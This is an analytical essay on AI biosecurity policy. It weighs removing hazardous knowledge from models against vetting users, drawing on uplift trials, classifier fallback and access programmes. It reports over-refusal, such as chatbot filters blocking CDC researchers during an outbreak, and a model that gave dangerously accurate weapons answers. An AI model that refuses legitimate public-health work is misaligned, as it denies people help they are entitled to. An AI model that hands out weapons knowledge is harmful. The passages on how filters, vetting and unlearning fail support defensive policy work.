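*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes an experiment that could help show how serious the reconstruction problem is. Researchers would make a model unlearn a known result and everything that implies it, then give the model basic tools and ask it to derive the result again. A computer would check the answer, for example as a formal proof. The proposal is meant to test whether AI can make scientific discoveries, but a developer could adapt it to compare two copies of a model, one with only the result removed and the other with its supporting facts removed too. If the first copy recovered the result much more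 often, that would be evidence against relying on removing only the result. The experiment could use a harmless theorem, so the researchers could publish everything.

### When the material is already public

Any document that a filter removes from web data was already on the web. Critics can therefore argue that keeping it from a model achieves nothing, because an attacker could download it.

Some public documents are much easier to find and use than others. A document might be in an old archive, in a language an attacker doesn't read, under a title that doesn't suggest its contents. The attacker would have to know that it existed, recognise its importance and judge whether it was accurate. A model that had learned the document might answer a plain question about it within seconds. Assembling public facts also takes work, as the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment found.

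This reply is strongest for obscure documents that contain a dangerous item in full. Removing a famous text from a model does little, since people can easily find it elsewhere. If the danger comes from combining many ordinary facts, a narrow filter may have no single document to remove, and the model could still help someone combine them.

Search tools weaken the reply further, because a model that can browse the web may find and translate the obscure document itself. The developer would then also have to screen the pages the model reads. The same classifier might do both jobs, but its false alarms would also block pages that researchers asked the model to read.

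## Which tier of knowledge novices and experts lack

Whether a developer should remove the intermediate tier or only the most dangerous one depends partly on which attackers the developer wants to stop. A novice who wants a biological weapon lacks the knowledge in both tiers, and trials with volunteers suggest that novices lack other things too. A trained virologist already has much of the intermediate tier, so removing it from a model hinders them less. AI companies similarly distinguish between novices and experts when they rate how dangerous a model is.

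### What each policy denies to each attacker

Suppose a beginner and a pastry chef both want to copy a bakery's famous cake. The chef can already bake a sponge and needs only the secret recipe for the filling, while the beginner needs help with everything. A chatbot with no knowledge of baking is no use to either of them. A chatbot that lacks only the secret recipe can teach the beginner to bake, but neither person can make the famous cake unless the chatbot can work out the filling from general baking knowledge.

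The same reasoning applies to weapons:

| What the developer removes | Attacker | What the attacker is denied if the model can't reconstruct the most dangerous tier | What the attacker is denied if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Novice or expert | Nothing | Nothing |
| Only the most dangerous tier | Novice | The most dangerous tier | Nothing |
| Only the most dangerous tier | Expert | The most dangerous tier | Nothing |
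| The intermediate tier, and the most dangerous tier with it | Novice | Both tiers | Both tiers, unless the model can also rebuild the intermediate one |
| The intermediate tier, and the most dangerous tier with it | Expert | The most dangerous tier | Little, because the expert can supply the missing background |

If the model can't reconstruct the knowledge removed from it, both removal policies deny an expert the same knowledge. Removing the intermediate tier as well mostly affects people who lack that knowledge, who include students and nurses as well as novice attackers.

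The weapon requires the most dangerous knowledge, which the model lacks under either policy. Also removing the intermediate tier helps if a novice finds the most dangerous knowledge somewhere else, for example in a leaked document. The novice might not understand the document, and a model without the intermediate tier would be worse at explaining it.

Removing only the most dangerous tier stops nobody if the model can reconstruct it. Removing the intermediate tier still hinders novices, because the model has less to work from. It hinders experts less, because they know what information to put in the prompt, and *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models can use information provided there. Better reasoning in models therefore strengthens the case for removing the intermediate tier, but only as a defence against novices.

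Real attackers don't divide so neatly. A virologist may be a novice in chemistry, and a group can recruit the expertise it lacks.

### How companies' thresholds follow the same split

OpenAI and Anthropic each set two levels for biological and chemical weapons:

| Level | Who the model could help | What it could help them make |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats |
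| OpenAI's Critical | Experts (or nobody, if the model can do the work itself with laboratory equipment) | Highly dangerous new threats (or, without human help, a regulated or new biological threat) |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Known weapons |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | Teams that lack rare expert talent | New weapons |

OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from a model with what the tools of 2021 could provide. It combines biology and chemistry in one category and relies mainly on biological tests, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High model could make existing routes to severe harm worse, while a Critical one could open new routes. The levels may change, since the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's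 *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. (The Critical rating that OpenAI gave Astra in September was for computer security.)

The novices the companies describe have a basic technical background. *CB Threat Models*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's policy, gives an undergraduate degree in a scientific or technical subject as an example. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy from an organisation that evaluates AI models, also distinguishes between enabling people without the relevant expertise and helping experts develop a "top-severity" weapon.

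Anthropic has reworded CB-2, its higher level. It used to describe help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but now describes a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, but the new wording looks harder to meet, because a model could save a team a lot of time without being able to replace its best scientist.

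In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and treated it as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic (2026) explains in its *Transparency Hub* that the model struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' summaries. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area didn't notice.

The CB-1 rating is partly a precaution. In its discussion of Claude Mythos 5.1, released the same month, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes this threshold.

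The CB-2 finding is uncertain too. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, calls this finding for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can therefore be useful to experts and still fall below the threshold. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out how much the later finding for Mythos 5.1 depends on tests that people have to run.

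Neither removal policy fits the higher levels well. Nobody has written instructions for a weapon that doesn't exist yet, so a developer has none to remove. Anthropic considers rare expert talent the limiting factor in developing new weapons. A model could make up for a shortage of talent by suggesting good ideas and judging which would work. Those abilities depend on reasoning as well as stored facts.

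The company's safeguards reflect this. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is much less capable than Opus 5.5 in this area, has filters that target help with known weapons. Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards that also limit dual-use biology research. An expert who already knows the facts in the intermediate tier could still use a model to do research with them, so concern about experts can be a reason to restrict that tier.

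### Whether experts already have the intermediate tier

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives some evidence of how much intermediate-tier knowledge experts have. Its 279 questions, 172 of which require images, cover laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so its questions belong mainly to the intermediate tier.

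*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert virologists scored only 22.2 per cent, even though they could use the internet, and 21.1 per cent on the questions without images. In the original 2025 study, the leading model outperformed 94 per cent of the experts, even on questions within their own specialities.

The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. Each question in the comparison lists 4 to 10 statements, and a person gets the mark only by identifying exactly which ones are true. If an expert had a 74 per cent chance of judging each statement correctly, and the judgments were independent, the expert would get a five-statement question right about 22 per cent of the time (0.74⁵).

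Experts know much more of the intermediate tier than novices do, but 74 per cent is still well short of complete knowledge, since guessing would get half the statements right. A model can fill gaps in what experts know, and removing the tier would deny them that help.

### Novices on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested how much models help novices with biology tasks on a computer. Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having access to models and having only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding tasks, mostly one each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. The available models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Anthropic's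 Claude Opus 4.

The table gives average scores on two of the tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons.

| Test | Novices with the internet only | Novices with models as well | Experts with the internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

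Novices with models did better than experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, novices scored 25.3 per cent and experts 32.5 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, because they had ample time, while experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Zhang and colleagues report that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate across all the tasks, but this figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

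Novices did not clearly benefit from models on one virology task, scoring 58.2 per cent without them and 53.4 per cent with them. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for this task, and they suspect this removed much of the models' advantage. If so, the result fits the idea that models help novices mainly by supplying knowledge they can't easily find. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

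The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2 per cent, almost twice the score of the novices who had access to them. So even when a model has the knowledge, a novice may not be able to get it out and recognise it as correct.

Safeguards seem to have made little difference, since 89.6 per cent of participants with models did not indicate any trouble with the safeguards. The study's tasks did not include planning an attack, so this result doesn't show how the models would have handled requests for the most dangerous knowledge.

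Anthropic has run a smaller trial that came closer to testing the most dangerous tier. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only basic internet resources and others with a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Zhang and colleagues say that Anthropic found notable uplift in its trials, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed no trials of this kind by six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Grading written plans also doesn't show whether anyone could carry them out.

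### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help with practical work in a laboratory. The randomised trial included 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers to block hazardous requests.

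From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks, which together represented the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was of a type used in gene therapy. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions beyond safety training, and participants could try each task as often as they liked. Assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

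The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 76 | 77 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The trial therefore did not detect an increase in completion from using models, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed one. One more success among the people with models would have made the groups' completion rates almost equal. The 95 per cent confidence interval puts the model group's completion rate between about a quarter of the internet group's rate and 2.6 times that rate.

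Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. They planned the trial assuming completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the rate the internet group achieved, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that models helped a little. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average. The researchers combined the tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

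Participants may also have lacked practical knowledge, such as how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show these things. In the DNA task, models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models ordered their first materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones.

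### Why the two studies can give different answers

The models probably don't explain much of the difference, because both studies used many of the same ones from mid-2025, but the tasks were very different. Most tasks in the study by Zhang and colleagues ended when a participant chose an answer, while people in the laboratory also had to carry out each step without spoiling the result. A person can pick the right fix for an experiment from a list and still be unable to carry it out by hand.

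The test questions also made the task easier for novices, because experts had written them in precise technical language that a participant could pass to a model. In the laboratory, a novice first had to notice that something was wrong and then describe it. Hong and colleagues point out that beginners may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next. This may be why 40 per cent of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, even though pictures might have helped with some problems.

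The studies also measured success differently. On a test, a participant could get half the questions wrong and still show a large improvement, but the main laboratory measure required success at all three core tasks. A model could help someone grow cells and have no effect on that measure if the person failed to assemble the DNA.

The two findings are compatible. Models from mid-2025 gave novices much better answers to questions in the intermediate tier, but those answers may have helped little with the practical difficulties of laboratory work. This weakens the case for removing the intermediate tier as a defence against novices, at least in biology. It doesn't show that the knowledge is unimportant, because the internet-only group could look up much of it too.

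### What the trials leave open

Both studies compared people who had complete models with people who had none. They didn't compare removing the intermediate tier with removing the most dangerous one, so they don't show which tier was responsible for any help the models gave. They do give a rough upper limit on what removal could have achieved in each setting, since a novice with a partly unlearned model would usually do at least as well as one with no model. In the laboratory, that limit was modest for a typical task, although the estimate was very uncertain.

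The studies also don't test the argument's prediction about experts, because Zhang and colleagues measured experts without models and Hong and colleagues recruited only novices. A model might help experts more than novices, because experts can spot its mistakes and already have the practical skills to act on its suggestions.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the laboratory trial left out. The researchers provided the equipment and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into a complete project.

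On the other hand, the results may understate the current risk, because more capable models have appeared since the study and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, particularly if developers connect models to tools that automate laboratory work. As in chemistry, such tools could make the knowledge in a model matter more.

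Researchers could compare the removal policies by repeating the trial with three versions of one current model: one complete, one missing the intermediate tier, and one missing only the most dangerous tier. They could use a harmless virus and treat the specific instructions for making it as the most dangerous tier. Both novices and trained biologists would need to take part.

Such a trial would have to be large. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeeded with one version and 13.2 per cent with another, a standard calculation suggests that each group would need about 320 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Three groups would require roughly 950 people, more than six times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. Easier tasks or scoring partial progress would reduce that number.

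## Keeping every tier in the model and restricting who can use it

A developer who takes the third position leaves all the knowledge in the model and uses the hazard tiers to decide who may get an answer. An approved vaccine researcher can still get help with expert virology, and the developer can correct a badly placed boundary between tiers without retraining the model. But the dangerous knowledge remains in the model, and unapproved users may be able to get it if the controls fail.

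### How one request is handled

Suppose Marta, who works at a small veterinary laboratory, asks a chatbot why one strain of a duck virus infects more species than another.

A safety classifier, which screens requests and answers, first estimates how hazardous the question is. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes four bands: clearly benign, very likely benign, dual-use and clearly harmful. Marta's question would probably count as dual-use because it is about host range. A question about keeping ducks healthy would be clearly benign.

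The system then looks up whether Marta has approval for this kind of work. The developer would need to have vetted her beforehand, because nobody can confirm her employer in the few seconds before an answer. The result depends on both the band and the approval. One possible set of rules is:

| Band | Marta has no approval | Marta has approval for virology |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly benign | Full answer | Full answer |
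| Very likely benign | Answer from a weaker model | Full answer |
| Dual-use | Answer from a weaker model | Full answer, with monitoring |
| Clearly harmful | Refusal, and a person reviews the account | Refusal, and a person reviews the account |

The second band is a safety margin. Anthropic's classifier blocks some requests that are almost certainly harmless, because a looser setting would let through more harmful ones.

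When the classifier blocks a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. This is a compromise between answering and refusing. Marta might still get a useful reply, since Opus 5 has also learned plenty of virology.

Falling back to a weaker model works only while that model can't help an attacker much. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic's tests in 2025 indicated that its older models could not yet meaningfully assist dangerous research, but its current ones are more able to complete complex scientific work. A developer therefore has to reconsider this approach whenever a newer model becomes the fallback.

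### NTI's risk levels and user checks

NTI designed its framework for specialised biological AI tools, such as programs that design proteins. These tools do fewer kinds of tasks than a chatbot does, so a developer can grade the whole tool instead of each request.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
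| 2: low | Trained on sequences from many forms of life, but not validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | Designs variants of a gene therapy virus that evade existing immunity, and is unlikely to work for other viruses | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4: high | Trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new data on what different variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

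People who use a hosted service send requests to the provider's computers and never receive the model itself. The provider can watch for unusual patterns and keep the safeguards on, so NTI asks these users for less proof.

The checks build up from one group of users to the next:

- Identifiable, legitimate users confirm an email address or phone number and show a link to a relevant institution or group.
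- Users who need a reason also confirm their identity more firmly, for example in a video call, and show that they belong to the scientific community. Publications can show this, as can an employer's work in the field.
- Users who need a specific project also supply evidence of it, such as grant documents, or the provider contacts a colleague who knows about the plans.

NTI adapted these checks from those used by companies that sell made-to-order DNA. When someone orders a sequence that resembles part of a pathogen, these companies often ask for more than NTI does even at level 4, including signed approval from a biosafety officer. The companies ship physical material, whereas an AI tool supplies only a design.

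People could disagree about which level a model belongs in. NTI suggests a higher level for models that work across many organisms, but its own example of a low-risk model also works across many organisms. It seems to stay at level 2 because it lacks experimental validation. A model's level can also change after someone downloads it. For example, further training on related viruses restored some of Evo 2's ability to model viruses that infect humans. Checking users when they download a model would not prevent this.

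### One model under two names

Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers in 2025. It vetted them manually, looking at whether their organisations were legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected information.

Anthropic later moved to separate products for public and vetted users. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the two new products are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1.

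| Request | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary biology and medical questions | Usually allowed | Allowed |
| Research and development in the life sciences | Passed to an Opus model | Allowed for approved life scientists |
| Finding flaws in source code | Allowed | Allowed |
| Penetration testing, writing exploits and searching compiled binaries | Passed to an Opus model | Looser limits for approved security professionals |

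Each field has its own access programme. Biologists in the Life Sciences Verification Program get safeguards suited to professional research, but restrictions on other subjects still apply. Anthropic developed this programme with the US government and had enrolled only its first participants when it released the model. At that time, the Cyber Verification Program offered certain Opus and Sonnet models with looser safeguards, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos models soon.

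Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, comparing their test scores gives a rough idea of how much the public safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent. Anthropic tested Fable with its safeguards on and says that passing tasks to weaker models probably lowered its results. Chance could explain some of the gap.

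OpenAI similarly restricts GPT-6 Astra's most advanced computer security abilities to a smaller group. The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet users for access to advanced biology capabilities. OpenAI also says it trains its models to "safely handle dual-use biological requests" and monitors for abuse.

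Anthropic and OpenAI seem to differ most in what they allow the public to ask. Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to refuse many biology questions because public health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers.

### Wrong refusals and wrong answers

Both approaches have caused problems. Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The researchers were trying to work with information about a pathogen during an outbreak of hantavirus, a type of virus that rodents carry.

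The summary omits which version of Claude they used, what they asked for and how much time they lost. The Journal published its investigation on 25 July 2026, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). On 15 May, the CDC (2026) held a briefing on its response to a hantavirus outbreak, which may be the same one. If the trouble began then, Fable 5's unusually strict filter was not the original cause, because Fable 5 wasn't released until June.

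The case is a good argument against strict filters but a weaker one against managed access. The CDC could easily pass a check on its identity and purpose, so approval in advance might have prevented the problem. If Anthropic had removed the knowledge from the model, approval would not have helped. Hospital doctors who suddenly needed the same information would be harder to accommodate, since few would have applied for access before the outbreak.

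Anthropic accepts some wrong refusals. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at the company, described this as "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution", according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. The company argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

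In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a narrower classifier, which in the company's tests reduced the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use research, but doesn't say how many it misses. The tests therefore show that the safeguards became less disruptive, but we can't tell from them whether the safeguards also became less safe.

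After OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users asked it about poisons and biological weapons. Experts who later read some of the conversations judged parts of the answers dangerously accurate, though users would also have needed materials and practical skill to act on them. OpenAI could only ban the accounts afterwards, when the users already had the answers.

### Precision

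With access control, the employee and the stranger can get different responses when they send a model the same request to find a flaw in the tram signals. This is impossible if the developer has removed the necessary ability.

A developer can also correct a classifier faster than it can correct a model's training data. Anthropic introduced its narrower biology classifier about two months after releasing Fable 5.

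It is still hard to tell what someone intends. Anthropic points out that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases of potentially dangerous biological research that the company reported, including work on the automated design of toxic venom peptides (small protein-like molecules). A classifier given one request from each project might not identify which was for a medicine.

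Knowing the user's employer doesn't always show whether a request is legitimate either. In another case, someone affiliated with a military research institute asked for help with a grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. An institutional email address would confirm where this person worked, but not whether the project was defensive. NTI's highest level would require a check of the project itself, but a grant application might make a dangerous project look respectable.

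According to Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, people rarely ask outright for a biological weapon. The larger concern is specialised help that adds up over many requests. Access control can deal with this better than a single refusal because the provider can look at an account's whole history. Anthropic has limited some suspicious accounts to older, less capable models, which reduces the help they get without cutting off someone who may be innocent.

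### When the controls fail

Removal has one clear advantage when a filter misses a request, because a complete model can answer the request, but a model that lacks the knowledge can help much less. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, a US research organisation, assumes that people will find ways around any single safeguard.

Vetting creates another point of failure, because a provider may approve the wrong person or someone may steal an approved user's account. Anthropic's check on information security addresses the risk of theft, but each new member of an access programme adds another account to protect.

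Monitoring can limit the damage if it reveals misuse early and someone acts on the warning. CybersecAsia reports that OpenAI banned the accounts in the ChatGPT cases but did not tell the authorities, and US law did not require it to. A banned user could then have tried another company's model.

Monitoring also requires access to conversations, which may contain patients' details or trade secrets. Anthropic plans to let business customers keep the monitored data on cloud systems they control, and by default the customer would do any human review. This protects privacy, but the review could be ineffective if the person responsible for it were also the one misusing the model.

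Removal can also fail, since a model may reconstruct the removed knowledge or find it with a search tool. The two approaches complement each other because a user who got past the filter would still have to make up for the missing knowledge.

Neither would do much against a government with its own weapons scientists. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but wouldn't by themselves slow a sophisticated state programme. She would combine them with screening of DNA orders, early detection of misuse, and the ability to trace an attack to whoever carried it out.

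### Models that anyone can download

Access control works only if the developer runs the model. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't check who uses it, read the requests, switch off an account or recall the copy. NTI suggests licences that forbid further sharing of high-risk tools, but a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack.

The developer of an open-weight model must therefore either remove knowledge before release or accept that anyone may use it. Filtering the training data is a more promising way to remove knowledge than unlearning, because its effects last longer when someone trains the model further.

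Open-weight models also make access controls on hosted models less effective. Guerra and her colleagues found that the open-weight models they tested had capabilities "quite comparable" to those of the leading models. If an open-weight model can answer a question about as well as Mythos 5.1, an attacker has little reason to apply for approval to use Mythos, though an honest scientist may still have to. Managed access matters most for abilities that only hosted models have, and perhaps only until an open-weight model catches up.

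Banning open-weight models would have drawbacks. Guerra notes that these models support open research and let organisations run AI without relying on another company. A hospital that can't send its records abroad might value this independence.

### Small laboratories and poorer countries

The usual signs of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions. NTI warns that new or poorly funded organisations, particularly in the Global South, may have trouble meeting the criteria. Marta might have no publications, and she might use a free email account because her laboratory has no website. A university professor could pass the same check in minutes, even if Marta's work were more urgent.

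NTI's interviewees recommended flexible criteria, with a person rather than an automatic check judging the evidence. NTI would also accept a reasonable explanation when the usual evidence is missing. This would help Marta, but it would also make the check easier to pass by lying and more expensive to run.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested building on the procedures that pharmaceutical companies already use for dangerous biological material. This could work well for a large drug company, but it doesn't help a small laboratory that has no such procedures. Access can also depend on an organisation's nationality. At release, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic said it was working with the US government to include international partners.

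Hosted services can make access fairer in other ways. A scientist who downloads a large model needs expensive computers and the skill to run it, while one who uses a hosted service may need only an internet connection. For example, anyone can use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download the model.

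The burden can also fall on small laboratories that build tools. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees explains that these committees have only recently learned to reward openly released software, and most would give little credit for a managed release. A laboratory would also have to pay to keep the service running for years. NTI wants funders to provide free or cheap hosting for developers who follow its procedures, which would help with the cost but not with promotion.

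Removing the knowledge avoids these checks and treats all of a model's users alike. But the loss is more serious for a small laboratory that depended on the chatbot than for a rich one that can hire a virologist or train its own model.

### A reduced model for most people

Li, Pan and colleagues proposed a combination in which the public would use the unlearned model and approved users would use the original. Fable and Mythos don't follow this plan, because both are the complete model with different safeguards.

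Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a service that combines vetting with a public filter. Vetting wrongly approves 20 of them, and the filter fails to stop 10 per cent of the other 980, which is 98 people.

| Arrangement | People who reach the complete model's dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|
| Complete model for everyone, with a filter for the public | 20 + 98 = 118 |
| Reduced model for the public, complete model for approved users | 20 |

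The second figure assumes that the removal works and that the reduced model can't reconstruct the removed knowledge. Even then, the combination does nothing about the 20 people who passed the vetting.

Removing a tier of knowledge from a model also withholds it from people whom a good filter would have let through. Fable 5.1 would usually give a nurse a full answer to an ordinary question about a virus, but a model without the intermediate tier might not. Removing only the most dangerous tier would spare her most of this loss, but it would make the missing knowledge easier to reconstruct.

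The same combination could help with open-weight release. A developer could publish the reduced model for anyone to download and keep the complete one on its own servers. EvolutionaryScale has done something similar with its protein model ESM3. It offers ESM3 through a hosted service and has openly released a smaller version for academic research.

Running two versions costs more than running one, although the developer could produce both from a single training run by using removable parameters. The developer would also have to keep vetting users for as long as it offered the complete model. If vetting were slow, scientists like Marta would have to use the reduced model while they waited.
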